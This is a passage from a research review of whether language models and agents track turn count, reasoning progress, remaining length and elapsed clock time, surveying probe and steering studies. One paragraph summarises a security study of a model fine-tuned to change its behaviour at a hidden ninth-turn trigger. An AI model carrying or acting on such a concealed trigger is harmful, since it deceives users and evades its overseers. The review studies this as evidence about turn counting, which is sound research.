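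*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a small set of directions that encode the order in which items appear in a text, and showed that changing them changes which items the model associates with each other. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), changing this order index from 4 to 2 made a model return the item from the second group in a list. How well the index forms seems to depend on architecture, since *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) found it degraded in models whose layers with positional encoding attend only to a nearby window of the text.

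A model can use an index like this to find something it has read, but the index is not a running total of the model's own steps. It may also fail on long lists. Zhou tested lists of up to eight facts, and the vectors for later facts were already closer together, much like Haiku's vectors for larger character counts.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured how far language models can keep a running count. They gave 205 models strings of identical items and found the length up to which each model's exact count was right more often than wrong. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627, and past its limit a model's accuracy collapsed. They also gave six open models sequences that mixed the target item with others. The target count and the total length could be read along nearly perpendicular directions in the models' internal representations,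 so these models were not simply treating length as the count.

Turning on written reasoning left the median counting limit unchanged across 77 models, though it used 224 times as many tokens. That seems to conflict with the large gains that Shan and colleagues found when models listed scattered records. Dai and Fan explain that a model can't tell which item in a row of identical items a written number refers to. The turns of an agent run usually differ, so an agent that writes down its count should be able to find its place again. An agent that never writes down its count may lose track after a few dozen turns. Dai and Fan also found that models with higher counting limits can complete longer tasks, even after allowing for general capability (a partial correlation of 0.74), but this result comes from 24 models and one of the 66 benchmarks they screened. They present the link to long tasks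 as a hypothesis.

### Turns in agent runs

Few studies directly test whether agents can count turns, perhaps because a harness can supply the number, so the agent doesn't have to count. The prompt in *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents can estimate the resources a task will need, includes the number of turns the agent has completed. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent is told after each step how many steps remain.

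The nearest direct test is a security study, *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* by Lu, He and colleagues (2026), which used a model fine-tuned to change its behaviour at the ninth turn of a conversation. The model did so whether the text so far came to about 1,800 tokens or 3,900, but it did not do so at the eighth turn of conversations with about 3,800. So a model can learn to act on turn number separately from length. This result doesn't establish whether models do this without such training, or whether they can do it at much higher turn numbers.

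Turn boundaries affect models that haven't been trained to count them. *MARS-Bench* (2025) presented identical sports records either in one message or split over 20 turns, and most models did worse with the split version, though the best did not. The paper attributes this to the extra markers between turns absorbing attention, which could happen without the model counting turns.

Turn number also confounds probes for other properties. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) probed models for whether a user had yet supplied enough information to answer a question, and reached an AUC of 0.925 to 0.935. A predictor using only word statistics from the user's messages reached 0.91. Among states at the same turn, a predictor given only facts about the conversation's design, such as its total number of turns and its length, outperformed the probe. To check for this kind of confound, *Disentangling Task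 Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares its failure probes with a baseline that uses token position and turn count.

More is known about how an agent represents the dependencies between its tool calls. When a customer-service agent looks up a user and passes the user's ID to a second tool, the second call depends on the first. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, graphed these dependencies for each of 105 runs of Qwen3-32B on simulated retail tasks. They used a linear probe to predict, from the residual stream at the ends of two calls, whether the later call used output from the earlier one.

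| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the residual stream | 0.869 |
| Shared words, tool names and call order | 0.830 |
| Call order alone | 0.792 |
| Probe fitted to random labels (average) | 0.491 |

Call order alone predicts dependencies between calls well because agents tend to make their calls in a standard sequence, but the residual stream carries some additional information. For indirect dependencies, where information passes through calls in between, the probe scored 0.986 and call order scored 0.823. Sun and Kazakov caution that the indirect case had easier negative examples. The probe's advantage disappeared on tasks where the model plans all its calls at once.

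Adding the true call numbers to the probe's input left its AUC unchanged at 0.869. The residual stream probably already contains the information those numbers would have added, but this evidence is indirect, and rough information about order might be enough for the probe. It is also unclear whether the agent uses the graph. When Sun and Kazakov copied states from a run with a different dependency into the model, the probe's output shifted slightly at a later call, but the agent's next tool call never changed.

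### Setting turns against tokens

To separate the effect of turn number from that of token count, researchers could fit a probe for turn number on ordinary runs of the hypothetical coding agent, which averaged 3,000 tokens per turn. They could then test the probe on runs with padded or shortened tool results.

| True turn | Tokens so far | Reading if the probe follows turns | Reading if it follows tokens |
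|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60,000 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 | 60,000 | 60 | 20 |
| 20 | 30,000 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 240,000 | 20 | 80 |

The harness must not number the turns, and the runs should vary in total length so that a probe can't get the count from relative progress. Some turns should contain several tool calls, to show whether the model counts turns or tool calls. The researchers should also stop some runs and ask the agent how many turns it has taken, once for an immediate answer and once after written reasoning. If the probe reads the count correctly but the immediate answer is wrong, the result would match what Venkatesh found for repeated words.

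To test whether an agent uses its turn count, researchers could tell it to write a summary after its twentieth turn. At turn 15, they would replace its internal state with one from turn 20 of another run of similar length in tokens. If the agent relies on the count, it should write the summary immediately. As a control, they would use a state from turn 15 of the other run, which should not trigger the summary. The replacement would have to cover more than one token. Dai and Fan found that editing the count at the final token had no effect, but replacing the states of the last eight to twelve items made one model continue from the new count in 10 of 13 cases.

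Compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier turns with a summary, can also test whether the model recomputes the turn number from the turns it can see. If it does, the probe's reading should drop after compaction and recover if the summary states how many turns it replaced.

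## Relative progress and remaining length

Relative progress, unlike a step count, depends on text the model hasn't written yet, so any sense of progress must include a forecast.

### A fraction with an uncertain denominator

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, borrow their definition from search algorithms, where progress is the number of options a program has examined divided by the number it will examine in all. For a model that has written k tokens of reasoning, this becomes

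progress = k / (k + expected remaining tokens)

The formula needs an expected number because models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same beginning can lead to different endings.

If a model has written 2,000 tokens and is equally likely to write another 500, 2,000 or 6,000, it could be 0.80, 0.50 or 0.25 of the way through, and the average of those fractions is 0.52. But the expected remainder is 2,833 tokens, so dividing the tokens written by the expected total gives 2,000/4,833, or 0.41. The two results differ because the longest ending raises the average length much more than it lowers the average fraction.

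Researchers usually label each token with its relative position in the one chain the model generated. A probe that minimises squared error on these labels should learn to predict 0.52, while a probe for remaining tokens should learn to predict 2,833, which implies relative progress of 0.41. Both predictions would be correct, so a small disagreement between two progress bars may only reflect which quantity each was trained to predict.

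Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues measured the ambiguity in three small reasoning models. For each model, they cut 500 solutions to competition maths problems at six points each and had the model finish every fragment eight times. A continuation's progress value differed from the average for its fragment by 0.065 for Qwen3-0.6B, 0.059 for the maths model DeepScaleR-1.5B and 0.027 for Qwen3-4B. These differences are roughly the lowest error any predictor could reach, because the residual stream depends only on the text so far and not on later random choices.

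The ambiguity is probably larger for agents, since tool results vary too. In the invented coding run, turn 10 came a quarter of the way through. If the test suite had passed on the first attempt, the run might have ended at turn 12, and turn 10 would have been 83% of the way through.

### A progress vector in the last layer

*Overclocking LLM Reasoning* (Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) is the best-known attempt to read progress from a model. The researchers used two DeepSeek-R1 models, a 32-billion-parameter one based on Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter one based on Llama. Both write their reasoning between two markers before they answer, so the thinking phase has a clear start and end. For the regression, the researchers had the models solve 30 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, and 30 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, five times each.

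They labelled token j of an N-token thinking phase with j/N and fitted a vector θ to the last layer's states:

predicted progress = θ · h

They call θ the thinking progress vector. It gave low errors on held-out problems, and a small nonlinear network did no better. A recurrent network, which reads the states in order and keeps a memory, did better, even on GSM8K after training on MATH-500. But such a network can count the tokens as they arrive, so its advantage may come entirely from counting rather than from the model's states.

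The same problem affects θ itself, because Eisenstadt and colleagues give no baseline that uses only token position. A probe that relied only on position should be less accurate on thinking phases of unusual length. The error stayed low for both short and long phases, which is some evidence that the probe does not rely on position alone.

The estimate can also fall. In one example, the model solves a counting problem, then at token 665 starts solving it again by another method to check its answer. Predicted progress drops clearly at that point, although the true value j/N never falls. Averaged over the dataset, words such as "again", "hmm" and "wait" lower the estimate, while "right", "so" and "okay" raise it. The model may be revising its forecast when it finds a reason to re-check, or the probe may have learned which words are common near the end.

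### Progress in tenths

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues used far more data and included position baselines. They had each of their three models solve about 25,000 maths questions once, divided every chain into ten equal bins, and trained linear probes to predict which bin a token came from. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The best probe, in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, was right 35.9% of the time and was off by 1.1 bins on average. Adding the model's states from the end of the question to the probes' input didn't consistently help.

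The researchers kept chains longer than 16,000 tokens out of the training data. On these longer chains, the same Qwen3-4B probe was right 21.2% of the time, and the best DeepScaleR probe fell from 30.7% to 13.1%. Accuracy would fall like this if the probes relied on token position, because token 15,000 always lay in the last tenth of its chain in the training data but is only halfway through a chain of 30,000 tokens.

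The simplest position baseline estimates progress by dividing the current token count by the average length of the model's solutions in the same dataset. On solutions of up to 16,000 tokens, its error was 18.5 percentage points for DeepScaleR and 23.7 for Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 15.7 and 19.2 for the best probes. On longer solutions, the DeepScaleR probe did no better than the baseline. The best Qwen3-4B probe had an error of 13.7 points, compared with 36.7 for the baseline, but on only 40 chains.

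The states seem to contain some information about progress beyond the token count, but for chains of ordinary length this adds only three to five percentage points. Even that may be an overestimate, because each figure is for the best of six probes and the baseline is crude. A curve fitted to predict progress from position would probably do better than dividing position by the average length.

### Models that print their progress

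Researchers can also train models to report their progress in text. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues fine-tuned models on written maths solutions, with a percentage inserted after each segment to show how much of the solution was complete. A model can extrapolate these percentages from its earlier reports without using the content of the problem. For example, if it printed 40% at token 1,000, it can print 50% at token 1,250. To discourage this, the researchers hid a growing share of the earlier reports during training, up to half.

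The best model, Qwen3-4B trained this way, had a mean absolute error of 0.161 on new maths problems, compared with 0.231 when trained without hiding. Dividing the length so far by the average total length gave an error of about 0.24. Extrapolating from the model's previous report gave an error of 0.168, so each new report added little to the last one. But removing all earlier reports from the text barely changed the model's error, so it can form its estimate from the reasoning alone.

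Qwen3-4B's accuracy on three maths benchmarks fell from 62.7% to 58.1% after fine-tuning on solutions that included progress percentages. Fine-tuning on the same solutions without the percentages lowered it to 57.6%, so the reports themselves did little to reduce accuracy. The reports could be much more precise, since their error of 0.161 is six times the spread between Qwen3-4B's own continuations.

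The same model's error of 0.157 on a set of logic and spatial puzzles outside mathematics is weak evidence of transfer, because dividing the token count by the typical solution length for each kind of puzzle gave an error of 0.061. The model's solutions to these puzzles were so similar in length that counting tokens was enough to estimate progress. Nearly all of the solutions were also wrong.

### How many tokens are left

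Predicting the number of remaining tokens directly avoids some of the trouble with fractions. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, did this with linear probes on all layers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For their baseline, a separate probe estimated the total length from the end of the prompt, and they subtracted one for every token written. Because the baseline accounts for the exact position, a probe can beat it only by using information that appears during the answer.

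| Average error on GSM8K, in tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the median remaining length | 70.2 | 124.3 | 91.7 |
| Countdown from the prompt | 44.0 | 94.5 | 82.9 |
| Probe at every token | 36.6 | 76.7 | 66.9 |

Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, matched it in two, and lost in five, including two of the three tests on long reasoning problems. Models seem to revise an estimate of the remaining length as they write, but a probe can't always exploit this. Merzouk and colleagues excluded every answer that reached their limit of 1,024 tokens. For Llama, this removed almost no GSM8K answers but about a third of those to the long reasoning problems, so the hardest cases to forecast are missing.

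Their analysis of "Wait" quantifies the reversals that Eisenstadt and colleagues saw. The word occurred 55 times in 1,287 solutions by Qwen3-4B. The estimate of remaining tokens rose by 73 on average at those points, compared with a fall of 0.7 at similar positions in other solutions. With 200 tokens written and 100 expected to remain, an increase of 73 would move a progress bar back from 0.67 to 0.54.

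Merzouk and colleagues point out that the probe may just give weight to the word "Wait" itself. Comparing the 55 cases could test this. The estimate should rise more before longer re-checks if the model is forecasting extra work, but by about the same amount each time if the probe is reacting to the word.

### Length before the first word

The countdown works as well as it does because the end of the prompt already contains information about length. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a linear probe to the state just before the first word of reasoning in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The probe predicted the number of reasoning tokens on competition maths problems with a correlation of up to 0.84. The researchers conclude that the models plan how long to reason.

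A model could produce this result without any plan, by recognising hard questions. The problems in this dataset have five levels of difficulty, and harder ones take longer. Sheng and colleagues found that the shifts in the state from the easiest level to each harder one all point in almost exactly the same direction, and are larger for harder problems. Merzouk and colleagues found that simpler cues also help. Predicting Llama's answer lengths on GSM8K from only the wording and length of the question improved on a constant guess by half as much as their probe did.

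Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested 12 kinds of task and reached the opposite conclusion. Predictions of reasoning length from the first few tokens were unstable on most of them. Only two tasks showed a high correlation, and both involve working through a list item by item, so the length of the reasoning follows the length of the list. The predictions failed on a third task, in which the model has to determine whether two points in a network lie on the same loop. The length of the reasoning there depends on the length of the path between the points, which the model can't determine without tracing the path.

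Both studies include competition maths, and their results on it conflict. Xu and colleagues turned the problems into multiple-choice questions, which may have changed how the models worked. The results on the other tasks are compatible. A model can forecast length from features visible at the outset, such as input size or how hard a problem looks, but it has no access to the length of a computation it hasn't done.

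Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *PARASCOPES*, tried to reconstruct upcoming text from the internal states of Llama-3.2-3B. At a paragraph break, they recovered about as much of the next paragraph as its first five tokens would reveal. When they tried to recover an outline of the whole text, they got the general subject but little detail. If larger models are similar, they can't forecast a text's length by adding up the parts of a detailed plan.

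A user can also specify how long a response should be. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* was an early attempt to predict response length by probing prompts, and *LARFT* (2026) applies such probes to models trained to follow length instructions. At the first word of the response, a probe could predict the final length only from about layer 10 upwards, whereas at the last word it could read the length so far in the shallow layers. This fits the earlier findings that models compute a running count of position in their first few layers.

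Some models have to settle the length of their answer early. A diffusion language model fills in a whole block of text at once and refines it over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one that was asked for two sentences about photosynthesis. After its first pass, it gave nearly 100% probability to blank padding at every position beyond 55, and the answer was 50 tokens long. Adding up the probability of real text at each position gives the expected length without a probe.

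### Speeding up the reasoning

To test whether the model uses this estimate, Eisenstadt and colleagues added their progress vector θ, multiplied by α, to the last-layer state while the model was thinking. The reasoning generally got shorter as α increased from 5 to 100.

They then measured how many problems the 32-billion-parameter model solved within a token limit, using 420 problems from MATH-500 and 300 from GSM8K. They compared steering against a prompt asking for a concise solution.

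| Correct answers by token limit | MATH-500: 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | GSM8K: 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 36 | 154 | 278 | 12 | 221 | 285 |
| Concise prompt | 53 | 211 | 316 | 16 | 224 | 285 |
| Steering, α = 100 | 100 | 201 | 284 | 36 | 245 | 285 |
| Both | 148 | 256 | 300 | 45 | 247 | 284 |

Steering helped most under tight token limits, where the unchanged model seldom reached an answer in time. At higher limits, the prompt beat steering on MATH-500, by 10 problems at 1,024 tokens and by 32 at 2,048. For the Llama model, the prompt beat steering at all six limits, and at 2,048 tokens steering alone lowered the number of correct MATH-500 answers from 112 to 102. Combining the prompt with steering gave the most correct answers at every limit except each dataset's largest.

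Eisenstadt and colleagues' counts suggest that steering increased errors, although they write that it did not. At 2,048 tokens on MATH-500, the Qwen-based model gave 2 wrong answers when unchanged, 5 with the concise prompt, 12 with steering, and 37 with both. Steering evidently removed some useful re-checking, though the wrong answers were still a small share of the answers given, except perhaps the 11% with both.

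### A bias on the output words

Eisenstadt and colleagues take the shorter chains as support for an active control signal inside the model. That doesn't follow, because of where they add the vector. They chose a point after all the attention layers, so as not to disturb the stored states that later tokens draw on. From there, the state only goes through a normalisation step before the model compares it with its stored vector for each word. Leaving normalisation aside, a word w with stored vector u(w) gets this score after steering:

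u(w) · (h + αθ) = u(w) · h + α u(w) · θ

The first term on the right is the score the word would have had anyway. The second depends only on the word, so it doesn't change with the position in the chain or the difficulty of the problem. One could compute u(w) · θ once for every word, delete the progress vector, and add these values to the scores at every step. The model would then write the same text without receiving any information about progress.

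A fixed list like this can easily shorten reasoning. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the list multiplies the odds between any two words by a constant factor. Suppose it divides the odds of "Wait" against "So" by three, and a solution contains ten points where the model would choose between them, taking "Wait" 30% of the time. Steering lowers that to 12.5%, which raises the chance of getting through all ten points without a re-check from 3% to 26%. Where "Wait" was already very unlikely, the same factor barely changes its probability, so the text stays coherent and the intervention can look sensitive to context.

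Normalisation complicates this slightly. Most current models divide the state by its overall size before computing the scores. If that size is r without steering and r′ with it, then

new score = (r / r′) × old score + (α / r′) u(w) · θ

(Here u(w) includes the fixed rescaling from normalisation.) The strength of the bias now varies somewhat with the state, and the model's own scores are slightly stretched or compressed, as they are when the sampling temperature changes. The bias still favours the same words in the same order. If the vector were added just before the last layer's MLP, the effect could depend more on context, but the altered state would still never reach attention.

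There is also reason to expect a last-layer probe to find such a bias, because the last layer's states lie close to the vectors of the words the model is about to write. Late in a chain, those are more often words of conclusion, so a probe for progress will lean towards them. Adding the probe's direction will then make them more likely, whether or not the model tracks progress.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found a last-layer vector that worked largely this way. They used reinforcement learning to train a single vector that would improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B at maths when added to its last layer. Although the vector closed more than half the gap between the original model and a fully trained one, its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the solution. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, gave about three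 quarters of the improvement.

A comparable test of the progress vector would list the words it favours and bias a few of them, for example by making "wait" less likely and the marker that ends the thinking phase more likely. If this shortens the reasoning as much as θ does, a progress variable is not needed to explain the effect.

### Interventions earlier in the network

Later layers can respond to a vector added at an earlier layer, but the vector also reaches the output directly. To separate these two effects, researchers could add the vector at layer 24 and subtract it just before the output. Any remaining change in length must then come from later layers that responded to it. Sinii and colleagues made a similar comparison with a vector for the second-to-last layer of the Qwen model. The vector helped more when it passed through the final layer than when it skipped that layer.

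Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B using the part of their probe for one layer at a time. At layer 24 of 32, average answer length on GSM8K ranged from 155 to 283 tokens as they varied the steering strength, compared with 227 without steering. At layers 8 and 16, most settings damaged the text or changed the length in the wrong direction. A vector that directly biases the model's choice of words would be expected to work only late in the network, but this result doesn't rule out a real length signal that forms late. Merzouk and colleagues didn't test a random vector for comparison, and they caution that the model may not use the length estimate when it isn't being steered. Sheng and colleagues could lengthen or shorten reasoning with their difficulty direction, and they trace much of the effect to a change in the score of the end-of-thinking marker, which a word bias could also produce.

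The cleanest evidence comes from much shorter texts. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had models shorten single sentences. A small network could predict the number of tokens written so far from the second layer's attention output, with an R² as high as 0.99. In Llama-2-13B, that output consists of 5,120 numbers, and the researchers multiplied the ones most informative about length by a constant. Negative factors made the summaries longer, while positive factors made them shorter only when the prompt stated how many tokens to keep. Changing the least informative numbers had little effect.

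A change in the second layer passes through nearly the whole network before it affects a word, so it doesn't simply bias the output. The pattern also fits a model that compares a running count with a target, since inflating the count shortens the text only when there is a target. But the count is of tokens written, so this experiment supports a length counter and provides little evidence about relative progress in a task of unspecified length.

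### The progress helix

Rufail, Huang and colleagues describe something closer to a true progress variable in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper. They analysed Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen models on GSM8K and an artificial arithmetic task. In a few dimensions of the residual stream, the state follows a curve that completes exactly one turn from the start to the end of a reasoning chain, regardless of its length. The turn becomes more pronounced in later layers.

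A frequency analysis of a finite chain can't find anything slower than one cycle per chain, apart from a constant, and even a quantity that rises in a straight line from beginning to end shows up most strongly at that frequency. One turn per chain is therefore less surprising than it sounds. A steady drift in vocabulary or token count could look like part of a rotation, so the case for the helix depends on the interventions.

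Rufail and colleagues report three interventions. First, they replaced the natural curve of the model's states with an artificial helix that turns at constant speed, and the model's reasoning collapsed. Second, they disabled the attention heads that contribute most to the signal, and the model wrote significantly longer chains of reasoning. Third, they moved the states onto a helix that turns faster or slower by a factor γ, which let them control the length of the output. Accuracy was highest at γ = 0.85.

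None of the three interventions adds the same vector at every step, so the argument about a fixed word bias doesn't apply to them directly. They differ in what they can prove, and the artificial helix did so much damage that it can't show how the model decides when to stop. Rufail and colleagues infer that the same dimensions also carry the numbers in the calculation.

Disabling heads avoids the output-bias problem best, because it adds no vector and removes information the model had computed. The longer outputs that result are consistent with a loss of progress information, since a model without it might fail to finish on time. But disrupting the model's calculation could also make its outputs longer. Disabling the same number of other heads that matter equally for accuracy would show whether the extra length is related to progress.

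Changing the speed of the helix gives the most specific prediction, but how informative the test is depends on the layer. In the middle of the network, later attention heads could use the altered position. In the last layer, the intervention would again affect only the output scores, through a word bias that changes as the chain goes on. One could distinguish these effects by moving the state from 30% to 80% of the way round for a few tokens in the middle of a solution, then stopping the intervention. If the model uses the helix to track progress, it should move to its final check or answer with steps still missing, whereas if the helix only favours certain words, the model should resume the calculation where it left off.

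## Clock time

Position, step index and relative progress all describe text, even when the model has to forecast part of it, but clock time does not. A transformer computes its residual stream from its weights and the tokens in its context window, and neither contains a measurement of seconds. If two commands differ only in how long they took, no probe on the model's state could distinguish them.

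The model can't measure its own writing speed either. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on a consumer graphics card. Some companies now offer the same model at several speeds, and it produces the same text at each one.

### Where an agent can find the time

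If the harness adds no timestamps, an agent that can run commands can still check the computer's clock, but it has to initiate the check itself.

Logs often contain incidental information about time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) searched coding agents' logs and found such information in every one. Test reports ended with lines such as "Finished in 2.34s", and file listings and version histories contained dates. An agent that lists its files early in a run and again later can estimate how long it has been working. The logs also contained the models' predictions of how long a step should take, but these don't measure the time that passed.

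When all of these are missing, the agent can only go by the amount of text.

### The token-time hypothesis

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, propose that language models treat tokens as units of time. Their token-time hypothesis relates the two by

seconds = tokens × V

where V is the number of seconds per token. For text the model writes, V is fairly steady. For text it receives, V could be almost anything, because a user may spend ten minutes on one sentence or paste in a long document in a second.

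Tool results cause the same problem. In the invented coding run, the first ten turns used 60,000 tokens in 20 minutes, or 0.02 seconds per token. The other thirty turns used 60,000 tokens in 160 minutes, or 0.16 seconds per token. An agent that applied the early rate to all the tokens would estimate 40 minutes for a run that took three hours.

Wang and colleagues collected 300 prompts, each with two responses of very different lengths, and asked models which response had taken longer to generate. In some versions they added token counts or timestamps. In others, the timestamps showed that the longer response had taken less time, and the correct answer was to follow the timestamps. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

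| Accuracy (%) | Text only | Token counts | True timestamps | Conflicting timestamps | Conflicting timestamps and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7 | 99.4 | 76.8 | 47.7 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.8 | 92.7 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.3 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 74.0 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8 | 99.9 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 87.9 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
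| QwQ-32B | 91.5 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

All six models associate longer text with more time. The two smallest do so even when the timestamps contradict it, while the two reasoning models (at the bottom of the table) almost always follow the timestamps. The models' explanations don't reliably show how they decided. In the last condition, Qwen2.5-72B cited the timestamps in 93% of its answers, but only about half of those answers were right.

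The text-only result is weak evidence of a sense of time. According to the prompt, one model had written both responses at a constant speed, so the longer response must have taken more time. A model could answer correctly by comparing the lengths, without any awareness of time passing.

### Working under time pressure

Wang and colleagues next tested whether models write less when a user is in a hurry. They put 2,017 questions to the same six models, with and without a sentence such as "Every second counts right now!!!". Urgency shortened the answers by an average of 10.6% on common-sense questions, 8.4% on school maths and 5.5% on difficult science questions. Accuracy hardly changed on the first two sets and rose by up to four percentage points on the third. But the models may have written less simply because "quick" and "brief" often appear together in their training text. Wang and colleagues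 raise this explanation, and their experiment can't rule it out.

In the third experiment, a game called BombRush, the model moves through an eight-by-eight grid to find a bomb before it explodes. At each step it receives a map, the bomb's distance and direction, and the number of seconds left. Every token of its reasoning takes time off a 300-second countdown, at a rate set separately for each model so that wordy models aren't at a disadvantage. An untimed version replaces the bomb with a treasure. In a hard version, the bomb moves and the model must spend time locating it.

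| Games won (%) | Untimed | Timed | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83 | 89 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89 | 85 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 67 | 78 | 74 |
| QwQ-32B | 97 | 96 | 90 |

In the timed games, Llama and QwQ wrote less per step as the countdown fell. They didn't do this in the untimed version, so getting closer to the target can't fully explain the decline. Qwen was brief throughout and changed little. However, all four models wrote more per step on average in the timed game than in the untimed one. The time pressure was also mild, because the rates were set so that a typical step took about ten seconds and the game ended after 20 steps, which left time to spare. Llama and Qwen never ran out of time in this version, but in the hard version, with up to 30 steps, they ran out in 24% and 30% of games, respectively.

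Some models' reasoning texts included the point that writing takes time. In the hard version, about half of QwQ's reasoning texts contained a remark that shorter reasoning would save time, while none of Qwen's did.

BombRush displays the remaining time at every step, so a model can react to the countdown without keeping track of time itself. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) compares agents with and without such a display. Pairs of agents negotiated the terms of a job offer, and they nearly always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was in clock time, agents that knew only the total often did much worse than agents that could see the time remaining.

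### Old information and expired plans

A tool result can go out of date between messages. If a user asks about free hotel rooms and asks again hours later, the agent should repeat the search, but it doesn't need to look up the radius of the Earth twice. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) introduces TicToc, a dataset for measuring how well agents decide whether to repeat a lookup. It has 76 scenarios, from stock trading to archive searches, and 1,864 conversations that end with a question about something the agent has already looked up.

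The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. What counted as long depended on how fast things change in that scenario. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from the information it already had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict. They scored each of 18 models by averaging how often it called the tool when a new call was needed and how often it made no call when none was needed. Random guessing would score about 50%.

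Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, as expected when the messages don't show how much time has passed. With timestamps on every message, no model exceeded 65%. Most models called tools more often when given timestamps, whether or not people thought a call was necessary. Models also made more calls in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, which suggests that they partly judge the age of information by how many turns ago they obtained it. The Qwen3 models quoted a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases.

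The models could read timestamps but didn't routinely use them. Telling them to be aware of the time elapsed had almost no effect. A longer prompt with worked examples helped advanced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 but few others. Training was much more effective. When Cheng and colleagues trained small open models to prefer the choices people had made, the models' scores rose sharply on scenarios that weren't in the training data.

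*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in newer models. In the test, a user books an appointment such as a medical check-up, returns to the conversation 30 or 120 days after the appointment, and asks how to plan the evening. Four reasoning models checked the clock in 105 of 112 cases, but many of their answers still treated the appointment as upcoming.

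In 342 of the 346 responses from these models in which the current date was available, the reasoning stated that the appointment had passed. In 116 of these, the final answer still told the user to prepare for it. Almost all of these errors came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which contradicted its own reasoning in 58 of 87 responses, and Qwen3.5-397B, which did so in 53 of 88. The newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never did. When the harness supplied a clock reading, errors rose from 18 of 93 responses after a 30-day absence to 30 of 93 after a 120-day absence.

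Putting the date in the user's message reduced the errors from 71 to 28 in 118 matched cases. Adding a note that the appointment's date had already passed reduced them from 73 to zero in 123 cases. In TicToc, however, stating the length of the gap helped little. This may be because Su and colleagues' note supplied the conclusion, whereas a model told that 20 minutes have passed must still judge whether that matters.

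### Giving the model the missing input

Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, supplied elapsed time to a model without putting it in the text. They encoded the number of seconds as 31 numbers: the sine and cosine of the time at 15 different scales, and a logarithm. At each layer where they added the signal, two linear functions of this code gave vectors γ and β, which changed the residual stream to

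h + α ⊙ (γ ⊙ h + β)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element, and α is a learned vector that sets the strength of the signal. The researchers kept the original weights of the model, Qwen2.5-3B, fixed and trained only the new parts and some small additions to the existing layers, about 0.3% of all parameters.

The task was to choose one of four actions. For example, if a stored result was valid for ten minutes according to the prompt, the right action would be to reuse it if five minutes had passed and to refresh it if twenty had.

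| What the model had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training, no time | 37.3% |
| No training, time in the text | 37.4% |
| Training, no time | 55.1% |
| Training, time as a hidden signal | 93.1% |
| Training, time in the text | 98.9% |

The model used the signal. When the researchers swapped in the elapsed time from another example, accuracy fell to 33%. When the false time called for a different one of the four actions, the model chose that action about 90% of the time.

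Models therefore fail at such tasks partly because they aren't given the elapsed time, and a small model can act on it once it is in the text. But the model also needs training, since the untrained model scored the same with the time in the text as without it. What the model learned was also narrow. It was right only 51% of the time on questions about when a usage quota resets, which had appeared in training only in combination with other conditions. Siavoshian and colleagues say that their model doesn't track time by itself. It relies on whatever time an outside clock reports.

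### How long will this take?

Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate, in seconds, how long they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a text. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Both gave somewhat longer estimates for longer tasks, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.35. Two small open models came closer on average, but their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual durations.

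The larger models may have judged a task's duration by how hard it sounded. In 11 pairs where the task labelled as harder was the quicker one, GPT-5 picked the slower task only twice, which is worse than guessing. On six longer tasks with tools, estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10. After ten minutes of work, GPT-4o estimated that it had taken 30 seconds.

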